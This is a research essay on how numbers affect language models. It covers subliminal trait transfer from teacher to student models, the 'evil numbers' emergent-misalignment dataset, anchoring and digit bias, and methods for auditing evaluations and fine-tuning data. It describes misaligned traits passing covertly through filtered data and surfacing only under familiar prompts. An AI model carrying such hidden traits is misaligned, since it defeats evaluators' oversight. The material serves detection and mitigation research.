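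Related traits therefore tend to leave related traces in the numbers. Hadley and Gultepe had argued that prompts about lions and tigers need not produce similar lists, because the connections between animals and numbers are arbitrary. Both claims can be partly right, since similar prompts may put the model into similar internal states, and even an arbitrary link from states to numbers could then give similar results.

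### The "evil numbers" dataset

Some numbers do have a meaning that a model could learn from. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues studied how fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. For one dataset, they told a model to be evil and had it write lists of numbers. They left the instructions out of the training data, as in the owl experiment, but the lists often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911.

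After fine-tuning on these lists, a model sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to numbers, mainly when a question's format was similar to that of the training prompts. Similarly, Nief and colleagues found that a preference for wolves appeared only under a familiar system prompt. In both cases, evaluators could have missed the change if they had worded their prompts differently.

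The unpleasant associations could explain this result without any hidden trace of the teacher. Cloud and colleagues therefore removed numbers with negative associations from a misaligned teacher's lists, and Gisler and colleagues report that the student still became misaligned. So such numbers are not necessary for the effect, though they may add to it.

A further test could compare fine-tuning on sinister numbers with fine-tuning on numbers that are merely famous. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026) contains suitable lists, with 666 and 911 in one category and 42, 1066 and 1729 in another. If the famous numbers had no such effect, the sinister numbers' associations would be a more likely cause than their prominence.

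### Why a trace of the teacher is not an anchor

An anchor's effect depends on its size, so 911 and 912 should have almost the same effect. In the evil numbers dataset, 911 matters because people have associations with it that they don't have with 912. In the owl experiment, the outcome is an animal's name, which an anchor can't pull higher or lower.

The shuffling result is the clearest sign that the size of the numbers does not explain subliminal learning. Shuffling a list changes the order of its numbers but not their average or range, so any pull toward their size should remain. However, the preference no longer transferred after shuffling.

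Subliminal learning doesn't require numbers. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models paraphrase sentences and filtered out any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a teacher with a preference for dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was still 18 points when every sentence insulted dolphins. The preference must have passed through the choice of words, much as it passes through the choice of numbers.

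Passing on a trait may not require a teacher model either. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned models on numbers from an ordinary random-number generator. They estimated how training on each number would affect the model's favourite animal, then used the estimates to choose which numbers to leave out of the training loss. This changed the animal. No teacher had generated the numbers, so the information came from the researchers' choice of which ones to train on. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model, so the size of the numbers probably doesn't explain the effect.

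These experiments neither confirm nor refute anchoring, because none of them compared students' numerical estimates after training on high and low numbers. A student could acquire a preference for owls from a list and also give higher estimates because its numbers were large. Detecting the second effect would require asking questions with numerical answers after training students on lists that differ in the size or frequency of their numbers.

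## Whether common numbers in training data attract numerical answers

The closest counterpart to anchoring in training would be a model whose judgments about unrelated things shift toward a number it has read very often. There is some reason to expect this, because language models learn to predict numbers the same way they learn to predict words.

### How a default distribution arises

During training, a model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Suppose that many texts look alike to the model up to the point where a number comes next, and that this number is n in a fraction f(n) of them. The average loss at that point is

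average loss = −Σ f(n) × log P(n)

The model's average training loss is lowest when the probability it gives each number, P(n), equals the share of these texts in which that number comes next, f(n). If the next number is 30 in 40% of these texts and 29 in 10%, the model does best by giving 30 a probability of 40% and 29 a probability of 10%. These probabilities are its default distribution.

A simplified formula shows why the default matters most when the model is unsure:

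P(n | question) ∝ default(n) × evidence(n)

Suppose a model is counting the letters in a list, and by default it is four times as likely to answer 30 as either 29 or 31. If its count fits all three equally well, it has a 4/6, or 67%, chance of answering 30. If its count favours 29 over each of the others by 98 to 1, it has a 95% chance of answering 29 and only a 4% chance of answering 30. Numbers in prompts likewise changed answers more when certainty was low.

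Relying on a default is sensible if it comes from similar cases. A model that doesn't know someone's height should guess near the average, which is ordinary learning of base rates. But it would be a mistake to favour 30 when counting letters just because 30 often appears in prices and speed limits.

### Accuracy on common and rare numbers

Early evidence that number frequency matters was about accuracy. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) counted how often integers occur in the Pile, the public dataset used to train three early open models, and compared accuracy on problems containing the most common 10% of numbers with accuracy on those containing the least common 10%. After two worked examples, GPT-J-6B solved 36% of multiplication problems overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first factor was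 common than when it was rare. For addition, it solved 88% of problems overall and the gap was 17 points.

These are correlations, and common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. The result also doesn't show that wrong answers moved toward common numbers.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) controlled for size by comparing each common number with its four nearest neighbours. GPT-4 counted the items in a list much more accurately when the correct count was the common number. For example, it was right 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% of the time when there were 29, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). A model that answered 30 whenever the count seemed close to 30 would produce this pattern without being any better at counting to 30. The comparison also shows only a correlation, since nobody changed how often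 either number appeared in GPT-4's training data.

The errors in a newer experiment fit this explanation less well. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B's errors on lists of 11 common words tended toward 12, but its errors on lists of 15 tended toward 14. Since 15 is probably more common than 14 in ordinary text, the model may have been biased toward even numbers rather than common ones.

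### Answers that models fall back on

Models that can't count what they are shown often repeat the same few answers. *CountVideoBench* (2026) had models count objects in 2,600 videos with 26 different true counts. One model answered 20, 30, 50, 12 or 10 for 79% of the videos. It answered 10 for 124 videos, but the true count was 10 in only 49 of them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered 1 when counting letters, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

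It is less clear that these favourites are the most common numbers in training data. In *RepProbe* (2026), where models counted repeated actions in videos, the frequency of each answer from 1 to 20 correlated moderately with the frequency of the corresponding number word (0.41, over only 20 values). When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL's usual favourite was "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2's was "eighteen". Neither is likely to be the most common number word in English.

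### Small digits

Benford's law describes the first digits of many real-world numbers. The probability that a number starts with d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

or about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar pattern in the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model. They then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic problem, chosen so that all ten digits were equally common in the correct answers. The models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, and the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

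The researchers also looked for neurons in the feed-forward blocks that favoured particular digits. The neurons' overall preferences across the digits had a correlation of 0.949 with the digits' frequencies in the training data. With so few digits, however, any two quantities that fall steadily from 1 to 9 will be highly correlated.

Switching off the 0.01% of neurons that most strongly promoted the digit 1 reduced that digit's share in Mistral-7B's answers to one task from 21.6% to 10.7%. This is causal evidence that the neurons affect which digits the model writes. It is much weaker evidence that they cause mistakes, because accuracy changed by only −1.4 to +1.3 percentage points across four models and four tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the intervention corrected 5.0% of the answers on one task but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so it must have changed about 5.8% from right to wrong.

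None of this shows that the training data caused the preference. *Benford's Curse* suggests in its abstract that it did, but says in its limitations section that establishing this would require changing the training data. A preference for a digit is also different from a pull toward small numbers. In one example, a model answered 161 instead of the correct 16, so the extra 1 made the answer about ten times too large.

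### Round numbers

Round numbers, common dates and small integers dominate the numbers in training text, according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026). Models also give many round answers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common confidence values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

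People also round their confidence, so models may have learned this as a convention for percentages. Dai and Wang therefore tried unusual scales, such as 7 to 79 and 3 to 38. The table shows the share of responses that were multiples of 5, which would be about 20% on each scale if every value were equally likely.

| Model | 0 to 100 | 7 to 79 | 3 to 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 75% | 58% |
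| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 81% | 65% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 89% | 70% | 59% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95% | 81% | 68% |

The preference weakened but remained strong, so it can't depend entirely on the familiar scale. Dai and Wang suggest that it comes from how often numbers appear in training text. But they changed only the scale, so their experiment is evidence that the scale affects the preference and doesn't establish where the preference comes from.

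*One Size Fits None* (2026) measured the same tendency in investment advice with an index that is 0 if a fifth of the recommended percentages are multiples of 5 and 1 if all of them are. The index ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. Requiring GPT-5.4 models to search the web lowered their range from 0.87–0.96 to 0.54–0.61. However, round percentages are a reasonable choice for a portfolio and probably common in the investment advice in training data, so a model could have learned how such advice is usually written without favoring round numbers in general.

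### Favourite "random" numbers

If common numbers attracted answers regardless of the question, models should also favour them when asked for a random number. Ansari (2026) tested this in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* by computing the probability that models with up to eight billion parameters assign to each integer from 1 to N.

Base models did not favour round numbers in the 1-to-100 range. Multiples of 10 received 0.92 times the probability they would have if all numbers were equally likely. In the instruction-tuned models, the ratio was 0.00. Even the base models gave 1, surely one of the most common numbers in text, only about a third as often as a typical number between the endpoints.

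Instruction tuning made number choices less uniform in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models that Ansari compared. In Gemma-3-4B, the total variation distance from a uniform distribution rose from 0.135 to 0.966 on the 1-to-30 range, and the tuned version chose 17 almost every time. But 17 became more likely in only ten of the 15 pairs, so tuning did not push every model towards the same number. The cause is unknown because the prompts for base and tuned models had to differ and the tuning data is not public.

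Instruction-tuned models therefore avoid round numbers when choosing at random but favour them when stating their confidence, which a single default distribution can't explain. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) also concludes that models' favourite random numbers don't come from the raw frequency of numbers in the training data. Models may instead have learned what people write in each situation, since people also avoid multiples of 10 when they want a number to look random.

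*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes a method that asks a model judge for random numbers to measure its number bias, then corrects its scores. One difficulty is that the bias in random choices may differ from the bias in grades. One version puts the grading instructions before the request for random numbers, which may reduce this problem.

A model's favourite number can even change with the range it chooses from. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found that Qwen3-4B strongly favoured 17 when choosing between 1 and 30, but chose it only 2% of the time between 1 and 40. Switching off a single neuron raised this to 77%, while switching off any of 100 random neurons with similar output weights had no noticeable effect. As with the neurons that favour 1, this is causal evidence about the network, but Huang and Liu say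 the origin of such preferences in training remains open.

### Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can show that number frequency causes a preference only by changing the training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) varied how often a model saw correct answers and answers from a consistent but false system. When the false system made up 60% of the examples, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of test pairs, and when it made up 80%, the model did so in 90%. Frequency affected the model's preferences, but the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the result does not show that frequency affects unrelated judgments.

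The closest test of whether common numbers attract answers comes from research on subliminal learning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in 10,000 lists written by a teacher model with a favourite animal. They then replaced every number in an ordinary model's lists with one drawn at random according to these frequencies. Training on the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

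The frequencies of numbers can therefore change a model's answer to an unrelated question. In Pythia, they account for much more of the preference than the earlier shuffling results suggest. But the answer was an animal's name, and the experiment did not compare large numbers with small ones.

### The missing test: high numbers against low ones

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on irrelevant high or low numbers and then asked it for unrelated estimates. Researchers would need two datasets that differ only in the size of their numbers. For example, both could contain the same 10,000 sentences about lockers and raffle tickets, with numbers from 210 to 290 in one and from 810 to 890 in the other. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on each dataset, then ask both copies to estimate quantities such as the length of a river or the age of a building.

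A logarithmic index would suit these questions:

training index = (mean ln estimate after high data − mean ln estimate after low data) / (ln 850 − ln 250)

If the estimates were 5% higher after the high numbers, the index would be 0.049/1.224, or 0.04. Recording the probabilities of candidate answers would also be worthwhile. Owusu and colleagues point out that anchors in prompts can shift predictions even when the final answer stays correct.

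Every training run should use the same settings. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that works this way, fine-tuning small models on invented answers to sums. The software also scores each answer together with an end marker, so that the probability of 2 does not include that of 20.

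The experiment needs several seeds per dataset, because two models can differ by chance even after training on the same data. If the average estimate varies by 5% between runs, an experiment with three runs per dataset would need a true difference of about 15% to find a significant effect four times out of five. With ten runs, about 7% would be enough. Asking the same few models more questions would not reduce the variation between runs.

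Researchers should train a third group of models on the same sentences with a string of X's in place of each number. This would show whether the high numbers raised estimates, the low numbers lowered them, or both.

Even a clear difference between the groups could have causes other than a general pull toward high or low numbers:

- **Base rates.** If the training sentences gave the lengths of rivers, higher estimates for another river would be ordinary learning. Locker numbers say nothing about rivers. A few questions about other lockers would still be useful, because a change in those answers would confirm that the model had learned from the data.
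- **Format and range.** A model trained to answer questions with numbers from 810 to 890 may give such a number to every question. Placing the numbers in the middle of sentences would make this less likely. The test could also offer lettered options that exclude both training ranges, so that a model would have to favour larger or smaller values without repeating what it saw.
- **Digits.** A model might merely write more 8s, which could turn 300 into 800 but also 950 into 850. A second pair of datasets could use the numbers from 210 to 290 and the same numbers multiplied by ten. These share their leading digits but differ in length, so an effect in both pairs would be hard to attribute to either feature alone.

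The questions should range from familiar facts to obscure ones, since any pull toward common numbers should be strongest where the model is least certain. I expect a small effect at most, because models' number preferences depend so much on the question.

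## How to check an evaluation for stray numbers

An evaluator can find out whether a number affects an evaluation without knowing how it affects the model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for testing AI systems are only beginning to emerge. However, published studies already supply most of the steps for this check.

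### List the numbers and mark them

The first step is to list every number in the finished prompts, not just the template, because a program may add dates, file names or item numbers. The next step is to mark each number as needed for the task, informative about the answer, or stray, meaning incidental. The table does this for a judge that grades essays.

| Number in the prompt | Mark | What to do |
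|---|---|---|
| Scale from 1 to 10 | Needed | Keep |
| Word limit that the judge must enforce | Needed | Keep |
| Word limit that a program has already enforced | Stray | Remove |
| Grade of an example essay | Informative | Keep and test |
| Score from an earlier round | Informative | Remove if the new score should be independent |
| Number of errors in the essay | Informative, but reveals the expected result | Remove |
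| Student ID, date or file name | Stray | Remove |
| 97 in the essay's title | Stray, but part of the essay | Keep and test |

Whether to mark a number as stray can depend on details of the evaluation. For example, an item number is stray if the items are in random order, but informative if they run from easy to hard.

The most dangerous stray numbers are those that differ between the systems being compared. If one system's files end in "v1" and the other's in "v2", an effect of those digits would look like a difference in quality.

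### Remove what the judge doesn't need

A program can usually store identifiers separately and attach them to the scores later, so the judge never has to see them. The prompt should also omit numbers that reveal the expected result. In the ErrorBench experiment, stating the number of errors improved models' counts far more than their proofreading, so Yang recommends leaving out expected counts unless the evaluation is testing how models respond to them. Users and other programs may still supply counts once a system is in use, so Yang also suggests tracking how often the system's outputs repeat them exactly.

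Removing a number changes the prompt, so old and new scores are no longer comparable. All systems in the comparison need new scores.

### Test the numbers that must stay

Suppose a judge scores customer-service replies from 1 to 10, and each reply has to quote the customer's ticket number. The evaluator can make three versions of every item, with ticket 112, ticket 987 and, as a matched control, ticket XXX. The number has to change in both the customer's message and the reply, or the reply will misquote it. The evaluator gives the judge each version in a new conversation, so that its other scores aren't in the context.

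The main result is the average difference between the high and low versions of the same item. Comparing each version with the control shows how much each number contributed.

The control also helps distinguish effects of content from effects of format. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of judges that scored research proposals. They gave both versions the same facts about a proposal, and used irrelevant facts as a placebo. The placebo changed the gap between the versions about as much as the relevant facts did, so they attribute the small effect to the format of the added text.

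The evaluator should store each score with its item's identifier. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept its results for individual problems but did not link them across conditions, so it had to use the averages of only three runs to test whether two conditions were equivalent.

### How many items to test

Suppose that a shift of 0.1 points would matter because the systems often differ by only a few tenths. In a pilot run, the differences between the high and low versions of an item have a standard deviation of 1.2. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items, which for one score per version is

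n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (standard deviation of the differences)² / (smallest shift that matters)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. This gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² / 0.1² ≈ 1,130 items

Detecting a shift of 0.05 would take four times as many items as detecting a shift of 0.1. With only 200 items, a shift would have to be at least about 0.24 for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

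Using the same items for both versions greatly reduces the number of items needed. If the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 2, a test with different items in each version would need about 6,280 items per version.

Some of the variation comes from randomness in the judge's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several scores per item can help. Suppose the judge's randomness accounts for 1.20 of the variance of 1.44 in the ticket example. With four scores per version, the variance falls to 0.24 + 1.20/4 = 0.54, and about 424 items are enough. But this takes almost 1,700 scores per version instead of 1,130. Repeated scoring is therefore useful when items are scarce, but adding new items is more efficient if they are easy to get.

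Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions where a model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions, which repeated samples can't reduce. If a judge gives its score without reasoning first, the evaluator can instead calculate the judge's average score from the token probabilities, which removes the sampling noise.

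### Reading the interval

A non-significant result doesn't show that a number has no effect because, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, a small enough evaluation can't detect anything. To show that any effect is too small to matter, the evaluator must choose a margin in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. The table shows how to read five possible results of the ticket test with a margin of 0.1 in either direction.

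| Items | Observed shift | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,130 | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.27 | The shift is large enough to matter |
| 1,130 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.09 | Any shift is too small to matter |
| 1,130 | 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Undecided |
| 100 | 0.05 | −0.19 to 0.29 | Undecided |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 | There is a shift, but it is too small to matter |

*NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on puzzles in English and Korean, reports a result like the one with 10,000 items. It set a margin of 10 percentage points. Four models had significantly different scores in the two languages, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points.

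The usual equivalence test, TOST (two one-sided tests), is slightly less strict than the table's criterion. At the 5% level, it requires only that the 90% interval lie inside the margin. Even so, if the true shift were zero, the ticket test would have only a 75% chance of establishing equivalence with 1,130 items. An 80% chance would take about 1,230 items, or more than 3,500 if the true shift were 0.05.

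The margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the typical disagreement between human annotators. For a judge that ranks systems, the smallest score difference that would change a decision is a better guide.

Evaluators who can't justify a margin can report the smallest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For a shift of 0.05 with 1,130 items, that margin is about 0.11. A reader who cares only about shifts above 0.2 can then conclude that the stray number doesn't matter. But the evaluator can't claim to have passed a test with a margin of 0.11, because any dataset passes if the margin is chosen to fit it.

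### Choices that can mislead

The measure should keep the direction of the shift. Yang also reports an unsigned index, which is 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash both when the stated number of errors was too high and when it was too low. The model's average total fell both times, by 0.25 and 0.46 errors. The high number therefore did not pull the total upward, but the unsigned index doesn't show this.

A test should include items the model is unsure about, since Owusu and colleagues note that models with low certainty are more susceptible to stray numbers. Tests of factual estimates should therefore include questions the model can't answer from memory, and tests of judges should include texts of middling quality. But a test with only such items would overstate the effect on an evaluation that contains mostly easy ones, so it is best to report results for easy items separately.

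A judge can also seem unaffected by stray numbers because it hardly responds to anything. Zhang and Yang found that Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of research proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. No ticket number could have shifted such scores much. Evaluators should therefore check that the judge separates clearly good texts from clearly bad ones. They should also run the control prompt twice, as Kaplan (2026) does with an unchanged model in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The difference between the two runs should be close to zero.

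An evaluation needs several wordings of the prompt because any one may behave unusually. For example, rephrasing the prompt made Mistral-Small 3.2's scores vary more, while its predecessor's scores stayed the same. But ten wordings of 113 items aren't 1,130 independent items. Kaplan writes six versions of each question but treats the question as the unit of analysis. Treating related items as independent can make results look far too precise. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independent questions.

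A result applies only to the model version that produced it. Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 did. Replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. Evaluators should record the exact version, the settings and the date, and keep the full inputs and outputs, because a provider may change a model without changing its name. Yang reached the models through an intermediary service and could not verify which versions had produced the answers.

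### Preregistration when reruns are cheap

An evaluator who runs many tests and reports only the most striking result will also mislead people. If a number has no effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Evaluators can choose from many tests of a model, as Vaccaro showed with 2,430 ways of measuring anchoring.

Vaccaro therefore recommends preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan gives the exact model versions, the full text of the prompts, the settings, the main analysis, and the rules for refusals and unreadable answers. It also lists how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. Researchers who want to test many combinations can register all of them, as long as they report every result.

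John Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Others argue that published code is enough, since anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it easier to search for a favourable result, and that published code shows only the version the researchers kept.

Vaccaro's reply is convincing because rerunning the published version can't show how the researchers selected it. Suppose a judge follows ticket numbers with only one of 20 wordings. Anyone who reruns that wording will get the same result and may wrongly conclude that ticket numbers affect the judge in general. Reporting the results for all 20 wordings would prevent this, and it takes almost no extra work once the researchers have run them.

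A dishonest researcher can still try different versions first and preregister the one that worked, but would have to lie about the earlier trials instead of merely leaving them out.

### Fine-tuning data written by a model

Fine-tuning data needs other checks because subliminal learning can pass on a teacher model's traits. People reading the numbers can miss the signal, since each list can look ordinary while the signal lies in patterns across thousands of lists. Filters can miss it too, because they remove only what someone knows to look for. Gisler and colleagues kept only paraphrases that a model judge scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases of neutral sentences, yet some of the teachers' preferences still passed to the students.

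Comparing number frequencies across whole datasets could show that two teachers differ, but not what a student will learn from the difference or whether that would be harmful.

Some training methods produce no suspicious text to filter. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that teachers' preferences passed to students more consistently this way than through number lists, and with less training.

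Evaluators should therefore record which model wrote or scored the data, including its version, system prompt and settings. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking this and testing the teacher for unwanted traits. The test should use the system prompt the teacher had when it wrote the data, because that prompt may be the source of the trait.

Using a student with a different starting point from the teacher's reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students on number lists and counted how many were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal. The table lists gains for only those students, in percentage points.

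| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The researchers tried many training settings, so the largest gains are extremes. They still show that a different starting point is not a guarantee.

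A control dataset from a neutral teacher, like the one in the owl experiment, is also useful. It should go through the same filters as the main dataset. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the data mattered much more than the seed for training, so it is better to generate several datasets from each teacher than to train repeatedly on one. If the suspected trait is in the teacher's weights, removing the system prompt won't make the teacher neutral, and an earlier version of the model may be a better source of control data.

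Behavioural tests after training should cover several traits separately, with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers looked like those of a model trained on correct advice until more than three quarters of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. In a preliminary run, an overall score for seven traits stayed the same even though two of the traits clearly changed.

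Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* that a trait can appear during training and then disappear. Anyone who might release an intermediate version of a model should therefore test that version as well as the final one.

Yanagisawa and colleagues also tested ways to prevent the transfer. Paraphrasing the prompts in the training data was unreliable. It worked better to penalise the student for moving away from the original model, with the strongest penalty early in training. When students learned from number lists, the penalty reduced the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points. When they learned from worked solutions to maths problems, it reduced the rise from 3.3 to 0.9 points, while the average gain in maths accuracy fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points.

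### Which checks are worth their cost

Listing the numbers and removing the stray ones takes little enough work to do for any evaluation. The full ticket test needs 3,390 scores, which cost about $34 at one cent each. That is reasonable for a leaderboard with close scores, but the test is unnecessary if one system leads by two points out of ten and ticket numbers don't differ between systems. Ordinary noise may be a bigger problem on a close leaderboard. *evalci* (2026), which describes a free program for calculating intervals and significance tests, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks in one public comparison were not significant.

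If a judge accepts or rejects answers, the test should count how many decisions change. Formal preregistration is most valuable for published claims about how models behave. For a company's internal evaluation, a dated file with the plan and all the results serves much the same purpose.

When a new version of a judge comes out, Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 calls on texts of known quality. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator should not use it. If it ranks the texts differently from the old judge, the evaluator should rescore all the old items. If only the average has moved, a correction is enough. An audit of about 200 calls is too small to detect a shift of 0.1 caused by a stray number.

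The source of fine-tuning data is always worth recording. A control dataset at least doubles the amount of training, so it makes most sense when the teacher and student models share a starting point and the teacher had an unusual system prompt or a known fault. If people wrote the data, there are no teacher traits to pass to the student. Comparing a short set of numerical estimates from before and after training would be a proportionate check in that case, since nobody has yet shown that the size of irrelevant numbers in training data affects a model's judgments.
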